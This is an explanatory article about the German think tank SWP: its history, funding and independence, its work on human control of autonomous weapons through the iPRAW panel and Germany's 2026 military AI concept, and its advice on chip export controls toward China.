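# Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) on artificial intelligence and security

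## What is SWP, and how does its advice on AI reach German policymakers?

The Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs) is a research institute in Berlin that advises the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, and the federal government on foreign and security policy. It also advises decision-makers at the European Union, NATO and the United Nations, and has had an office in Brussels since 2009. SWP has a permanent staff of about two hundred and describes itself as one of Europe's largest foreign policy think tanks. Its core funding comes from the federal budget. Its researchers treat artificial intelligence mostly as a problem between states: weapons that select their own targets, export controls on chips, international rules for AI, and the use of AI to weaken democracies or monitor populations.

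### Founding

SWP's founder, Klaus Ritter, came from the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), West Germany's foreign intelligence service. The BND sent Ritter to the United States in 1959 to see how American think tanks worked, and Ritter later left the service to run the new institute. The institute's own histories leave this out. SWP's *History* speaks of a "private initiative", and Zunker (2012), in *Die frühen Jahre der SWP*, calls the American stay a sabbatical. (Albrecht Zunker was SWP's deputy director until 2004.)

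About thirty people from academia, business and public life also formed a private association, which adopted the foundation's first statutes in June 1962. Its treasurer, Richard von Weizsäcker, who later became federal president, raised the capital. In SWP's fiftieth-anniversary brochure, Ritter recalled that the sum was 50,000 marks and gave two reasons for starting small and private. Research funding in Germany was a matter for the states, so a purely federal institute would have faced a legal obstacle. He also wanted the institute's independence fixed in law before politicians became involved.

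In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a nuclear test ban treaty, and the West German government learned of it two days before they initialled it. Members of the Bundestag concluded that West Germany lacked the expertise to defend its interests in such talks. On 21 January 1965 they voted unanimously to ask the government for a plan for an independent research centre on strategy, disarmament and arms control. SWP dates its federal funding from that vote, though by Zunker's account the government took another year and a half to declare that SWP was the centre parliament had wanted.

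SWP soon began receiving requests for advice. In the summer of 1966, the government's disarmament commissioner asked it whether West Germany should buy or build anti-missile missiles, and whether the planned non-proliferation treaty would allow this. SWP's later work on autonomous weapons also concerns a new military technology and a treaty that might limit it.

### Money and control

The Bundestag approves SWP's grant each year as part of the Chancellery's budget. In 2024 the grant was €18.6 million, up from €12.5 million in 2015. More than two thirds of it went on staff. Outside funders added €5.4 million for particular projects, up from €2.15 million in 2015, so their share of the combined total rose from about 15 to about 22 percent. SWP's *Sponsors and Funding Institutions* lists the European Commission, private foundations, the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and several federal ministries,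 so some of this project money also comes from the German government.

A Council supervises the institute, approves the general direction of its research and appoints its management. The Council has three groups: one representative of each party in the Bundestag, senior ministry officials, and figures from academia, business and public life. The head of the Chancellery is always one of its two deputy presidents. No group has a majority, and elections require two thirds of the votes.

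That rule is a little less protective than it sounds. On the membership list in SWP's *organs of the trust*, which predates the 2025 change of government, nine of the 23 members came from the Chancellery and the ministries. Nine votes are enough to block a director, though not to install one. The ten members from outside both the government and the Bundestag could also block a director, so in practice any director needs the consent of both groups.

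The director since 2020 has been Stefan Mair, a political scientist who had worked at SWP earlier in his career.

### From research question to briefing

SWP's statutes require it to do its research "in consultation with" the Bundestag and the government. The German phrase, *im Benehmen mit*, is an administrative law term meaning that the institute must hear their views but does not need their agreement. Most of this consultation is about a research framework that SWP draws up every three years. According to SWP's *Legal Status*, researchers from all divisions help to prepare the framework, and they consult an academic advisory board and a "Dialogue Group" of ministry officials and parliamentary group staff. The Council then adopts it.

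The framework sets only broad fields. Mair, Paul and Schneckener (2006), in *Wissenschaftliche Politikberatung am Beispiel der Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP)*, described two layers of planning beneath it, a yearly plan for each research group and a work plan for each researcher. The framework ran for two years then, and some details will have changed since. Under this system, a researcher proposes a question about, say, military AI, and has to fit it to the framework and to the goals agreed with colleagues and management. A ministry can press its interests while the framework is being prepared, but it cannot order a paper, because SWP accepts no research commissions.

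SWP's papers go through fact-checking, copy-editing and internal peer review, in which colleagues review the draft rather than outsiders, as at an academic journal. SWP publishes them either as short papers, usually of four to eight pages (SWP-Aktuell in German, SWP Comment in English), or as longer studies (SWP-Studie or SWP Research Paper). Each carries a note that it reflects its authors' views. According to SWP's *How We Work*, its roughly seventy researchers may hold opposing views, and the institute itself takes no position on political issues.

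Besides publishing, SWP researchers brief officials and members of parliament, speak at committee hearings, and hold invitation-only meetings. Most of these meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Mair and colleagues also called it established practice for diplomats and Bundeswehr officers to join SWP's research groups for long periods.

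SWP was originally meant to give its advice quietly. Volker Perthes, its director from 2005 to 2020, said in a eulogy for SWP's founder, Klaus Ritter, that Ritter had never been one to advise by loudspeaker (Perthes (2015), in *Trauerrede Prof. Dr. Klaus Ritter*). Ritter mentioned "non-papers" that SWP could not publish in his day because they drew on confidential material, and the statutes still call for publication only "where appropriate".

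Outsiders therefore see only part of the advice and cannot tell how large a part. Leaks occasionally reveal more. American diplomatic cables that became public in 2010 and 2011 included a conversation with Perthes about Iran's nuclear programme at the US embassy in Berlin in January 2010. He later told the *Guardian* that he had suggested that "computer failures" and "unexplained occurrences" were preferable to military strikes. This private remark was close to what he said publicly, since he assumed in an article published the same month that covert sabotage programmes already existed. But one conversation is not enough to show that private and public advice usually agree.

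### Where AI sits in the institute

SWP has seven research divisions. Five cover regions of the world, and two, Global Issues and International Security, cover subjects that cross regions. A separate centre studies Turkey. The divisions study AI where it overlaps with their existing fields. SWP has no division for AI and no dedicated programme on AI safety, meaning research on making AI systems reliable and keeping advanced ones under human control.

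Two arrangements span SWP's divisions. The institute's website groups publications by research area, including "Digitalisierung, Cyber, Technologie" (digitalisation, cyber, technology), which is listed in the site menu above a job advertisement, *IT-Engineer (d/m/w) Server-Betrieb und IT-Sicherheit*. SWP also has a research cluster on cybersecurity and digital policy. The WebMonitor, a regular reading list, has headings for AI. Ministry staff can use it to find material that SWP's specialists consider worth reading, but it doesn't include the specialists' assessments.

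SWP's researchers on AI come from different disciplines. The political scientist Anja Dahlmann, the physicist Marcel Dickow and the international lawyer Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan wrote on autonomous weapons. Much of that work was connected to iPRAW, an international expert panel that SWP coordinated with money from the German Foreign Office. Annegret Bendiek works on the EU's cyber and digital policy, and Daniel Voelsen on the global governance of digital technology, including AI. A 2023 paper on export controls extends the research to trade policy and relations with China.

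SWP's researchers can tell a ministry what a treaty text would commit Germany to, or how Beijing is likely to read a new licensing rule. They do not train or test AI models, and they depend on other people's findings about what the systems can do. SWP has seventy researchers for all of foreign policy and only a handful for AI, so a departure or the end of a project grant can remove a good part of what the institute knows about a subject.

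### The dispute over independence

SWP depends on funding from the government it advises. The Chancellery checks how it spends the grant, and ministries are represented on its Council and help shape its research framework. This raises the worry that SWP may avoid conclusions the government would not welcome.

SWP's defenders respond mainly by pointing to its rules. Mair and colleagues stressed that SWP belongs to no ministry, unlike the government's departmental research institutes, and that it takes no instructions and does not carry out policy. It serves all ministries and, above all, parliament, including the opposition. SWP also argues that its core grant protects its independence, because an institute with secure funding does not need to seek commissions. Zunker called the Council a shield against party interference and bureaucratic meddling. Because each author is responsible for their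 own text, nobody has to approve its conclusions as the institute's official view.

These safeguards protect well against orders from above, but less well against researchers' own caution. A researcher on military AI needs officials who will talk, and officials talk more readily to people who have not embarrassed them. This can influence a paper without anyone issuing an instruction. Project money makes the problem worse than the core grant does. When the Foreign Office pays for an expert panel on a subject that its own diplomats are negotiating, it has a direct interest in the panel's conclusions, even if it never asks to see a draft.

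The defence also comes almost entirely from insiders: a founder, a deputy director, and a co-author who now heads SWP. As outside support, SWP notes that the German Council of Science and Humanities, which advises the federal and state governments on research policy, has stressed the value of independent research. That supports the principle but doesn't show whether SWP's authors soften their criticism of the government. The most useful evidence on that is in the papers themselves. If authors regularly say in public that the government of the day is wrong, there is much less reason to worry. German governments have taken positions on autonomous weapons and technology exports, so SWP's authors have had government positions on AI to disagree with.

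### Three grades of evidence for influence

A think tank's independence matters little if policymakers don't listen to its advice. Evidence that they do comes in three levels of strength, which are easy to confuse.

The weakest evidence of influence is access, meaning that researchers meet officials, testify at hearings and sit on panels. Access proves little in SWP's case because its statutes and Council guarantee regular contact, and because an official can hear a briefing and then ignore it.

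The next kind of evidence is a match between advice and policy, where an author recommends something and the government later does it. A match suggests influence, but it can have other causes. The author and the minister may both be reacting to the same war or the same American decision. Many other advisers may have urged the same step. The ministry may also have influenced the author, which is a real possibility at an institute whose researchers spend so much time in closed meetings with officials.

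SWP's best-known project shows how hard it is to trace the institute's influence. In 2013 it published "New Power, New Responsibility" with the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation. The paper called on Germany to take on more international responsibility, including military deployments, and peace activists attacked it sharply. Early in 2014 the federal president, the foreign minister and the defence minister all gave speeches in Munich that closely matched its theme. The paper probably influenced these speeches, but it probably also recorded a change of mind already under way in the ministries, since the project's fifty or so participants included government officials and members of the Bundestag.

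Documented adoption, the strongest grade of evidence, means that a government text cites the paper, an official credits it, or a ministry document contains a distinctive proposal that had previously appeared only in SWP's work. Such traces are rare for any think tank, and confidentiality makes them rarer for SWP, because the kind of briefing note that changes an official's mind usually stays unpublished. A missing trace is therefore only weak evidence that the advice had no effect.

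It is not evidence of success either, though people at SWP have sometimes been relaxed about the difference. Zunker left it to others to judge how useful the institute's advice had been, then quoted Christoph Bertram, its third director, who compared SWP's work to raindrops falling on the sea, which would be too salty without them. Nobody can test that claim, but a match between paper and policy can be tested a little further by asking whether the proposal was unusual when the author made it and whether the government had previously opposed it.

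## What has SWP advised on autonomous weapons and military AI?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. Some air defence systems already work this way in simple, predictable surroundings. Since 2014 states have been meeting in Geneva to discuss what to do about weapons that could work this way almost anywhere. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose protocols restrict landmines and incendiary weapons, among others. A Group of Governmental Experts has led the talks since 2017, according to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

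From 2017 to 2022, SWP's researchers worked mainly on rules that would keep people in control of autonomous weapons. In 2024, a Bundeswehr officer who was a visiting fellow at SWP argued that the German armed forces should adopt AI and drones much faster.

### The expert panel

In March 2017, SWP used Foreign Office money to set up the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) with the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University. The panel's job was to give the Geneva group independent expertise, though it had no official role in the group.

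iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017) lists twenty members, three of them from SWP. The others included researchers from the PIR Center in Moscow, the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv and China's National University of Defense Technology. They planned to meet in Berlin seven times in two years, for two and a half days each time, under the Chatham House rule. They tried to reach consensus on their recommendations. Agreement among specialists from these countries would be worth having, since their governments disagree, but the Chinese member missed the meeting on computational methods.

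The panel published its findings as "Focus on" reports. SWP's Anja Dahlmann and Marcel Dickow edited the first, *Focus on Technology and Application of Autonomous Weapons* (2017). The second, on computational methods, contains the panel's main technical argument. Armed forces divide an attack into steps: they find a possible target, identify and locate it, track it, choose a weapon and get legal approval, strike, and check the result. If software handles several steps in a row, an early error carries over into the later ones. For example, a system that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may then track and hit the bus accurately. iPRAW also pointed out that commanders need a weapon to be predictable, but that an enemy who can predict its behavior can deceive it.

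Reports on the human-machine relationship and on ethics followed in 2018. iPRAW's *Concluding Report* (2018) was meant to be the end of the panel's work, but the panel continued with iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) and iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021). The latest clear evidence of the panel is from July 2022, when Hoffberger-Pippan, Vohs and Köhler (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, described themselves as playing a leading role in it. It is unclear when or why the panel ended. By May 2023 Dahlmann had moved to a peace research institute in Hamburg, from which she sent a Bundestag subcommittee her written evidence, *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (2023).

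### Human control instead of autonomy

For years the Geneva talks focused on defining autonomy. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Dahlmann and Dickow, 2019) explains why this was so difficult. A broad definition would cover air defence systems that states already own, and most of these states, including Germany, do not want to give them up. A cut-off date could exempt older systems, but a software update might then make an exempt weapon far more autonomous. Nobody has settled where "automated" ends and "semi-autonomous" begins. In a networked system, one component can pick the target and another can fire, so the decision to kill may not be made in a single machine.

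iPRAW therefore wanted states to stop trying to define autonomy and to specify what people must still understand and be able to do. In a 2019 statement to the expert group, iPRAW argued for this with two imaginary weapons. Both select and engage targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions. The second does the same, and then also fires back at the place the munitions came from.

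For the first weapon, the panel thought that careful design and continued supervision after activation could be enough. The second needs more, because the enemy launcher may be next to a block of flats, or its crew may have since surrendered. Someone has to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement before the weapon fires. The two weapons have the same autonomous function but need different kinds of human control, so a definition of autonomy does not help decide what to require of each.

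The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than iPRAW wanted. It shows that autonomy alone is the wrong test, but states could also distinguish the two weapons by their targets and ban autonomous attacks on people, without mentioning human control. Such a rule would be simpler to draft, although it would have to address tanks, which have people inside them.

iPRAW's concept of human control has two components. The first is situational understanding: the operator knows what is happening around the target and what state the weapon is in. Civilians may walk into the area, a soldier may surrender, or the system may malfunction. The second component is the ability to intervene. Engineers have to build both into the weapon, which iPRAW called control by design, and military procedures have to ensure both during operations, which it called control in use. The operator does not need to understand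 the software, but must be able to tell why the system produced a particular result.

How much control a weapon needs depends on the circumstances. Dickow presented a scale of human control at an event during the April 2018 talks, reported in Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018). It runs from an operator who checks the situation frequently and has to act to start an attack, down to one who has no live picture and no immediate way to step in. Dahlmann called this lowest level "boxed autonomy", in which people take all the precautions beforehand and the machine follows set procedures if it detects a fault. In its 2019 statement, iPRAW described the box as limits in time and space, and warned that these can reduce the harm a weapon does but do not make the weapon more predictable.

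This scale is useful, but it lets governments claim human control over a great many weapons by confining them to a defined area, because even a weapon that nobody watches and nobody can stop has a place on the scale. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, acknowledged part of this problem. They found fairly broad agreement that people must keep a decisive role in killing, but none on what this requires in practice, which they gave as one reason the talks had stalled.

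The distinction between control by design and control in use spread to other experts. Asaro welcomed it in a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, and credited iPRAW's report. However, he was not speaking for a government, and he was himself a member of iPRAW.

### What Dahlmann and Dickow wanted from Germany

Dahlmann and Dickow started from the coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018, which both committed the German government to work for an international ban on weapons that exclude people from the decision to use force. Yet Germany had no working definition of the weapons its diplomats were asking other countries to outlaw, and the defence ministry's 2016 White Paper did not mention military robotics.

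Dahlmann and Dickow wanted the German defence ministry to address autonomous weapons in a strategic document, since the Bundeswehr might one day use them. The US Department of Defense had issued a directive of this kind in 2012. The German document would explain what the government meant by human control, set political and legal limits on autonomous functions in Bundeswehr weapons, and keep military research within those limits. The Bundestag could then debate the document and pass a resolution supporting its principles.

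The next step was a common position among the EU's member states, which was hard to reach in 2019. Austria wanted a comprehensive ban, Britain was still a member and opposed regulation, and France had not shown openness to a binding treaty. But France and Germany had agreed on the importance of human control in a joint paper in 2017, and Dahlmann and Dickow thought that an EU position built on this could have a decisive influence in Geneva. At the time, 28 states supported a ban, while the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea opposed one. Dahlmann and Dickow considered a non-binding political declaration the most likely outcome and worried that it might halt further negotiations.

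Their legal case for human control is that the laws of war address people. A commander must distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the harm of an attack against its military purpose. Even if software could do this one day, the human would still be legally responsible and would therefore have to decide. They also feared that weapons acting at machine speed could escalate a crisis before anyone could correct a mistake.

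Dahlmann and Dickow argue that an autonomous weapon violates its victim's dignity, however accurate it becomes, because a machine does not understand what it means to kill and reduces its target to a data point. An unguided shell doesn't recognise its victim as a person either, though they could reply that a human decided to fire it. Since a human also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, the dignity argument depends on how much that person must know about who will die, which is part of the unsettled question of what human control requires.

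Some of their technical premises are now badly out of date. They described the digital assistants of 2019 as collections of pre-programmed answers and expected machines to lack any understanding of their surroundings for the foreseeable future. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the case for human control now has to rest on law, ethics and the danger of escalation, and much less on what machines can't do.

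Dahlmann and Dickow's warning about assistance systems has held up better. These systems filter data and offer a commander a set of options, so the commander may formally make the decision but can choose only from what the software has selected. Dahlmann and Dickow doubted that people could really follow how the software arrived at those options, and called the resulting shift of competence to machines a "creeping development".

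All this was convenient for the Foreign Office, which funded iPRAW (as Dahlmann and Dickow disclosed in an endnote) and had been active in the international debate since 2013. Dahlmann and Dickow's main demand was directed at another ministry. In the 2022 paper, however, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues suggested that Germany still had no national position partly because the Foreign Office and the defence ministry disagreed. They also criticised France and Germany for limiting their joint proposal to "lethal" weapons, since other weapons can cause great suffering too. Foreign Office funding did not stop SWP's authors from publicly criticising German diplomacy, at least on this subject.

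### Arnold's case for speed

In SWP's *New Technologies for the Bundeswehr* (2024), written two years into Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine, Lieutenant Colonel Torben Arnold argued that German forces would not survive on a modern battlefield unless they quickly adopted AI, unmanned systems and loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then dive at a target. Nearly all allied armies already had loitering munitions or were buying them, but the Bundeswehr had not yet decided whether to buy them.

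Arnold blamed a procurement system that plans thoroughly and slowly, and the attention given to fighter aircraft, frigates and tanks, which pushes aside smaller projects that connect weapons, sensors and commanders. The proposed remedy was to reserve about 10 per cent of the defence budget, but the paper is inconsistent about what the money is for. One passage reserves it for AI alone, while the conclusion also includes digitalisation and other new technology.

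This need not conflict with the earlier work. The 2022 paper had already advised Germany to stay open to new technology and to consider the military benefits of autonomy, such as speed, precision and the protection of soldiers. Arnold wanted people to supervise loitering munitions and noted that an operator can call off an attack until shortly before impact. This combination satisfies both parts of iPRAW's concept.

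Jamming is harder to reconcile with human control. Arnold wanted drones that can continue on their own and follow their last command when the enemy cuts the radio link, and Dahlmann and Dickow recognised the same military need. But an operator who has lost contact with a drone can't intervene, so one of iPRAW's two components is missing just when autonomy is most useful. That leaves only boxed autonomy, and Arnold did not discuss how strict its limits should be.

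The two papers also disagree about decision support. Arnold wanted AI to combine data from satellites, drones and human reports and propose courses of action; "the human then makes the decision". Arnold saw this as a good example of cooperation between people and machines, while Dahlmann and Dickow see it as a point where human control may start to weaken. Arnold closed with the maxim "What the machine can do, it must do, the rest is left to humans." Dahlmann and Dickow would first decide what must remain with humans, regardless of what machines can do.

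### The defence ministry's 2026 concept

In April 2026 the German defence ministry (BMVg) brought into force a concept for AI across all its areas of responsibility. The public version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (BMVg 2026), is largely based on a classified one. The concept includes a section on human control, seven years after Dahlmann and Dickow asked the ministry for a strategic document on the subject.

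The section does not give a definition in the strict sense. It notes that states have no common understanding of how to put human control into practice, and then lists conditions that France and Germany consider necessary, "among others". Under these conditions, people must:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
- test and certify the weapon, and be able to monitor its reliability;
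- set the rules for its use and a precise frame for each mission, including the goal, the types of target, the duration and the area;
- carry out the legal review that the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires for new weapons;
- take responsibility for using it, including for any violations of the laws of war, and keep it within a responsible chain of command.

Much of this resembles iPRAW's work, and the frame for each mission is close to the panel's "box". But the list does not include the ability to intervene during an attack. The ministry also distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires this, and that less interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea than in a city. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues made nearly the same comparison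 in 2022, between cities and autonomous submarines, but they suggested requiring a person to monitor the weapon in cities and intervene if necessary, which the ministry's concept does not require.

A footnote defines lethal autonomous weapons, in wording agreed with the Foreign Office. Such a weapon is primarily meant to use lethal force solely against persons. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. Few weapons, if any, would meet all these conditions. iPRAW's second imaginary weapon, which fires back at the source of an attack, would probably not count, because it need not learn anything and its main target may be a launcher rather than a person. Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues had doubted whether China wanted regulation, because its definition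 was so narrow. Germany's definition raises the same doubt about Germany, since an international ban based on it would restrict the Bundeswehr very little.

The concept is evidence of influence of the middle grade, a match between advice and policy. The ministry produced the kind of document SWP's authors had called for, and some of its content is similar. But the section on human control cites the Paris Declaration, a 2025 political statement on keeping human control over weapons that use AI, and not SWP or iPRAW. The proposal was also not unique to SWP. Dahlmann and Dickow pointed to the American directive as a model and to a 2018 study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation for further ideas. iPRAW may have helped to shape the Franco-German position behind the list, since its members presented their work in Geneva and the German ambassador closed their 2018 event. That is only evidence of access,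 and the Foreign Office may equally have influenced the panel it was paying for.

The concept's plans for combat are closer to Arnold's. BMVg expects AI to improve the whole chain from sensor to weapon and make battle faster and more precise. Commanders could combine AI and weapons at short notice to overwhelm the enemy's leadership. Under the concept, risk assessments must also count the risk of *not* using AI, and the rules should not significantly restrict or delay its responsible use. Dahlmann and Dickow had wanted a document that would set limits, but this one is at least as much about removing obstacles.

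The concept does address the problem of assistance systems. It requires that AI support decisions and not make them, that staff be able to spot implausible suggestions, and that units in critical areas keep practising without AI. It also lists excessive trust in AI and the loss of skills as risks.

Allied armies and the war in Ukraine were pushing the ministry in the same direction as Arnold's proposals, which weakens the match as evidence of Arnold's influence. Arnold's one unusual proposal was the 10 per cent share of the budget. The concept's section on planning and procurement sets no such share and provides for widely used AI systems to be funded largely through a single budget programme.

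### Europe and the talks in Geneva

The EU's member states still disagreed about autonomous weapons in 2022, when Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues again urged Germany to seek a joint position. The EU did bar its European Defence Fund from paying for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Dahlmann and Dickow had recommended such a limit, but this is weak evidence of SWP's influence, because the European Parliament had also asked for an exclusion and negotiators had already agreed the wording by the time the pair's English paper appeared in March 2019.

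States endorsed guiding principles in Geneva in 2019. Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022* reported that the last review conference, in December 2021, agreed to extend the expert group's work into 2022. Russia boycotted the next round of talks, and Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues thought it very likely that states would declare the group a failure in July 2022. They advised Germany to prepare for discussions in NATO, the EU and the UN General Assembly.

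The group continued its talks despite that forecast and adopted a report in May 2023. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it obliges states to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. That mostly restates existing duties, so the forecast was more accurate about the lack of progress than about the end of the talks.

The group's current mandate expires at the end of 2026, when the next review conference is also due. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) called this a critical juncture at which states must decide whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. It also warned that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. Dahlmann and Dickow had similarly complained in 2019 that the debate on autonomous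 weapons paid hardly any attention to assistance systems.

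## What has SWP advised on export controls for chips and other advanced technology?

Military AI runs on the same kinds of specialised processor as commercial AI, and training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Very few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC leads in production, and the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. American companies supply 42 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment and almost all the software for designing chips, according to SWP's *New US Export Controls* (2023). A government with authority over one of these suppliers can delay a rival's AI industry, and the United States has tried to do this to China since October 2022.

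Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in Washington, and Laura von Daniels, head of SWP's Americas division, wrote *New US Export Controls* for European officials who had to decide how far to follow the United States.

### How the controls work

An export control forbids a transfer or requires a government licence for it. American controls start from lists of goods, technology and services. Whether a listed item needs a licence can depend on the destination country, what the buyer will do with the item (the end use) and who the buyer is (the end user). The US Department of Commerce decides some applications case by case. Others face a "presumption of denial", which means almost certain refusal. The rules also cover blueprints and know-how, and they still apply when a foreign buyer resells American goods.

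Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, cause most of the difficulty in export controls. A radiation-hardened satellite chip is plainly a defence article, but an ordinary chip from an electronics shop can also end up in a missile.

The furthest-reaching American tool is the foreign direct product rule. When Washington blacklisted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, foreign suppliers took over the business that American firms lost, and some of those firms had an incentive to move production abroad to keep selling to it. In August 2020 Washington therefore barred companies from selling Huawei any chip made with American equipment, even if the chip had no American parts. Nearly every chip factory uses such equipment. The rule hurt Huawei badly, though the company survived.

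### Russia and China compared

Chorzempa and von Daniels based their argument on two cases from 2022. In one, the United States and 37 other countries imposed similar controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. The United States exempted these partners from its foreign direct product rule because their own controls had the same effect. Russia's imports collapsed at first, but the controls did not end the war.

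In October 2022 the United States cut China off from high-end chips for AI and supercomputers and from the equipment to make them. It acted without its allies' explicit consent, and reportedly reached a deal with Japan and the Netherlands, the other main producers of the equipment, only in January 2023.

A single country's export controls can fail in two ways. A buyer in a third country can import the goods legally and pass them on, which American inspectors cannot check without local help. A foreign competitor can also sell a similar product and use the revenue to overtake the American firm. Chorzempa and von Daniels cited the example of satellites, on which the United States imposed stricter controls than any other country in 1999. Its share of the market fell from 73 to 25 percent in a decade. Over time, manufacturers can also avoid the rules by replacing American parts in their products,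 which leaves Washington with less leverage the next time.

The paper opens by claiming that unilateral controls on China "will not be effective", which is too strong for its own evidence. The unilateral Huawei rule worked, at least for a while, and the paper later acknowledges that such controls can succeed where the United States holds a chokepoint. Its better argument is that there are few chokepoints, and that using them gives everyone else a reason to get rid of them.

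### The advice to Europe

European governments had been reluctant to extend the Russian model to China, since they feared for their trade. Chorzempa and von Daniels replied that doing nothing also had a price. American rules already restricted what European companies could sell, more were likely to follow, and a Europe that stayed out of the discussion would have no influence on them. They advised the EU to work with Japan and South Korea as well, so that the partners together could stop Washington from deciding alone what to control. Their recommendations were to:

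- keep updating EU and national control lists, although Russia's war had frozen the Wassenaar Arrangement, the forum in which Western states and Russia had coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods;
- evaluate more centrally how member states apply the controls, to close loopholes and assure each government that its firms are not losing sales to exporters elsewhere in the EU;
- make investment screening part of the same system, because a Chinese company that cannot buy a technology may be able to buy its maker, and have member states share their risk criteria and refusal rates;
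- adopt controls strong enough to persuade Washington to drop the foreign direct product rule for trade between Europe and the United States;
- reduce trade barriers between allies whose controls are strong enough to prevent diversion;
- draft a European proposal for a successor or supplement to Wassenaar, and turn the improvised coordination on Russia into something permanent.

The fourth recommendation is the most important and the most doubtful. The 2022 exemption was easy to grant because Europe and the United States wanted nearly the same controls on Russia, but they want different controls on China. To earn an exemption for China, the EU might have to adopt most of the controls that Washington was going to impose anyway.

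### Who can stop a German sale?

ASML's most advanced machines contain lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. ASML has about 5,000 direct suppliers, and China cannot replace them all at once. In *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?*, Tordoir and Meyers (2024) therefore expected Chinese toolmakers to try buying directly from these suppliers.

Berlin has the clearest power to refuse. IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* notes that export control is a national competence, and EU law allows member states to adopt controls similar to the American ones. In 2024, Tordoir and Meyers found Germany reluctant to adopt such controls. China accounted for 19 percent of Zeiss's sales and 11 percent of Trumpf's, and Berlin also feared retaliation.

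The EU maintains a common control list but does not decide whether to grant export licences. When it revised its dual-use rules in 2021, it largely avoided giving itself the power to impose national security controls without agreement in a multilateral forum.

The Dutch government cannot control optics that go straight from Germany to China. If the German firm delivers them to ASML instead, they leave the Netherlands inside a machine whose export the Dutch government can block. It has required licences for ASML's most advanced models since 2019 and for a wider range since 2023.

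Washington can press Berlin to refuse a sale. Von Daniels (2024), in *Economy and National Security*, mentioned rumours from that March that the United States was pushing Germany to control exports of lenses for ASML's machines. Washington could also apply the foreign direct product rule if the German firm relies on American technology. Tordoir and Meyers thought it had held back because it feared that European firms would remove that technology to escape the rule. Berlin can therefore stop a sale by itself, but Washington may still be able to block one that Berlin approves.

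ASML once had to apply for both Dutch and American licences for some of its older machines, until the Dutch government aligned its controls with the American ones and took over the licensing, as Domino Theory reported. Chorzempa and von Daniels had recommended roughly this bargain, but it did not settle the matter. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict China's access to the same class of machine and to support for those already delivered. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

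### The case against strict controls

Chip companies object first to losing sales, because revenue from China helps pay for the research that keeps them ahead. The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Zeiss has warned that the American measures would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains.

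Tordoir and Meyers found little sign of such losses by 2023. China's share of ASML's sales had risen from 14 percent in 2022 to 26 percent, and ASML's production capacity limited its sales there more than regulation did. But the Dutch government widened its controls only during 2023, so these figures can't show what a much stricter regime would cost.

The companies also argue that controls speed up China's efforts to replace them as suppliers. ASML has made this case against the MATCH Act, as 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) reported. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* replies that China was pursuing this goal long before the controls. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC received money from a state chip fund in 2015, and its competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. CSIS adds that China made the most progress in the kinds of equipment that no government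 controlled. The first point is convincing, but the second is weaker because governments tend to control the equipment that is hardest to make, where progress would have been slow anyway.

In *The Return of Power Politics to the Market* (Hilpert, Lohmann and colleagues, 2026), SWP's Daniel Voelsen found it plausible that the chip controls had slowed Chinese AI somewhat. But the hardware shortage apparently also pushed the Chinese company DeepSeek to make its software more efficient, and software is much harder to stop at a border. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that by October 2026 the controls had helped keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese rivals were finding ways to narrow the gap.

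A third objection is that Europe would be tying its trade to decisions made in Washington. Tordoir and Meyers noted that the United States appears to have licensed its own companies to sell China machines that compete with ones ASML could not export. According to IEP Bocconi, Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the talks with the Dutch. Chorzempa and von Daniels would answer that Europe is exposed to these decisions whether it cooperates or not, and that a common position at least gives it something to bargain with. That is probably right, but it depends on the American government keeping its agreements.

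### What has happened since

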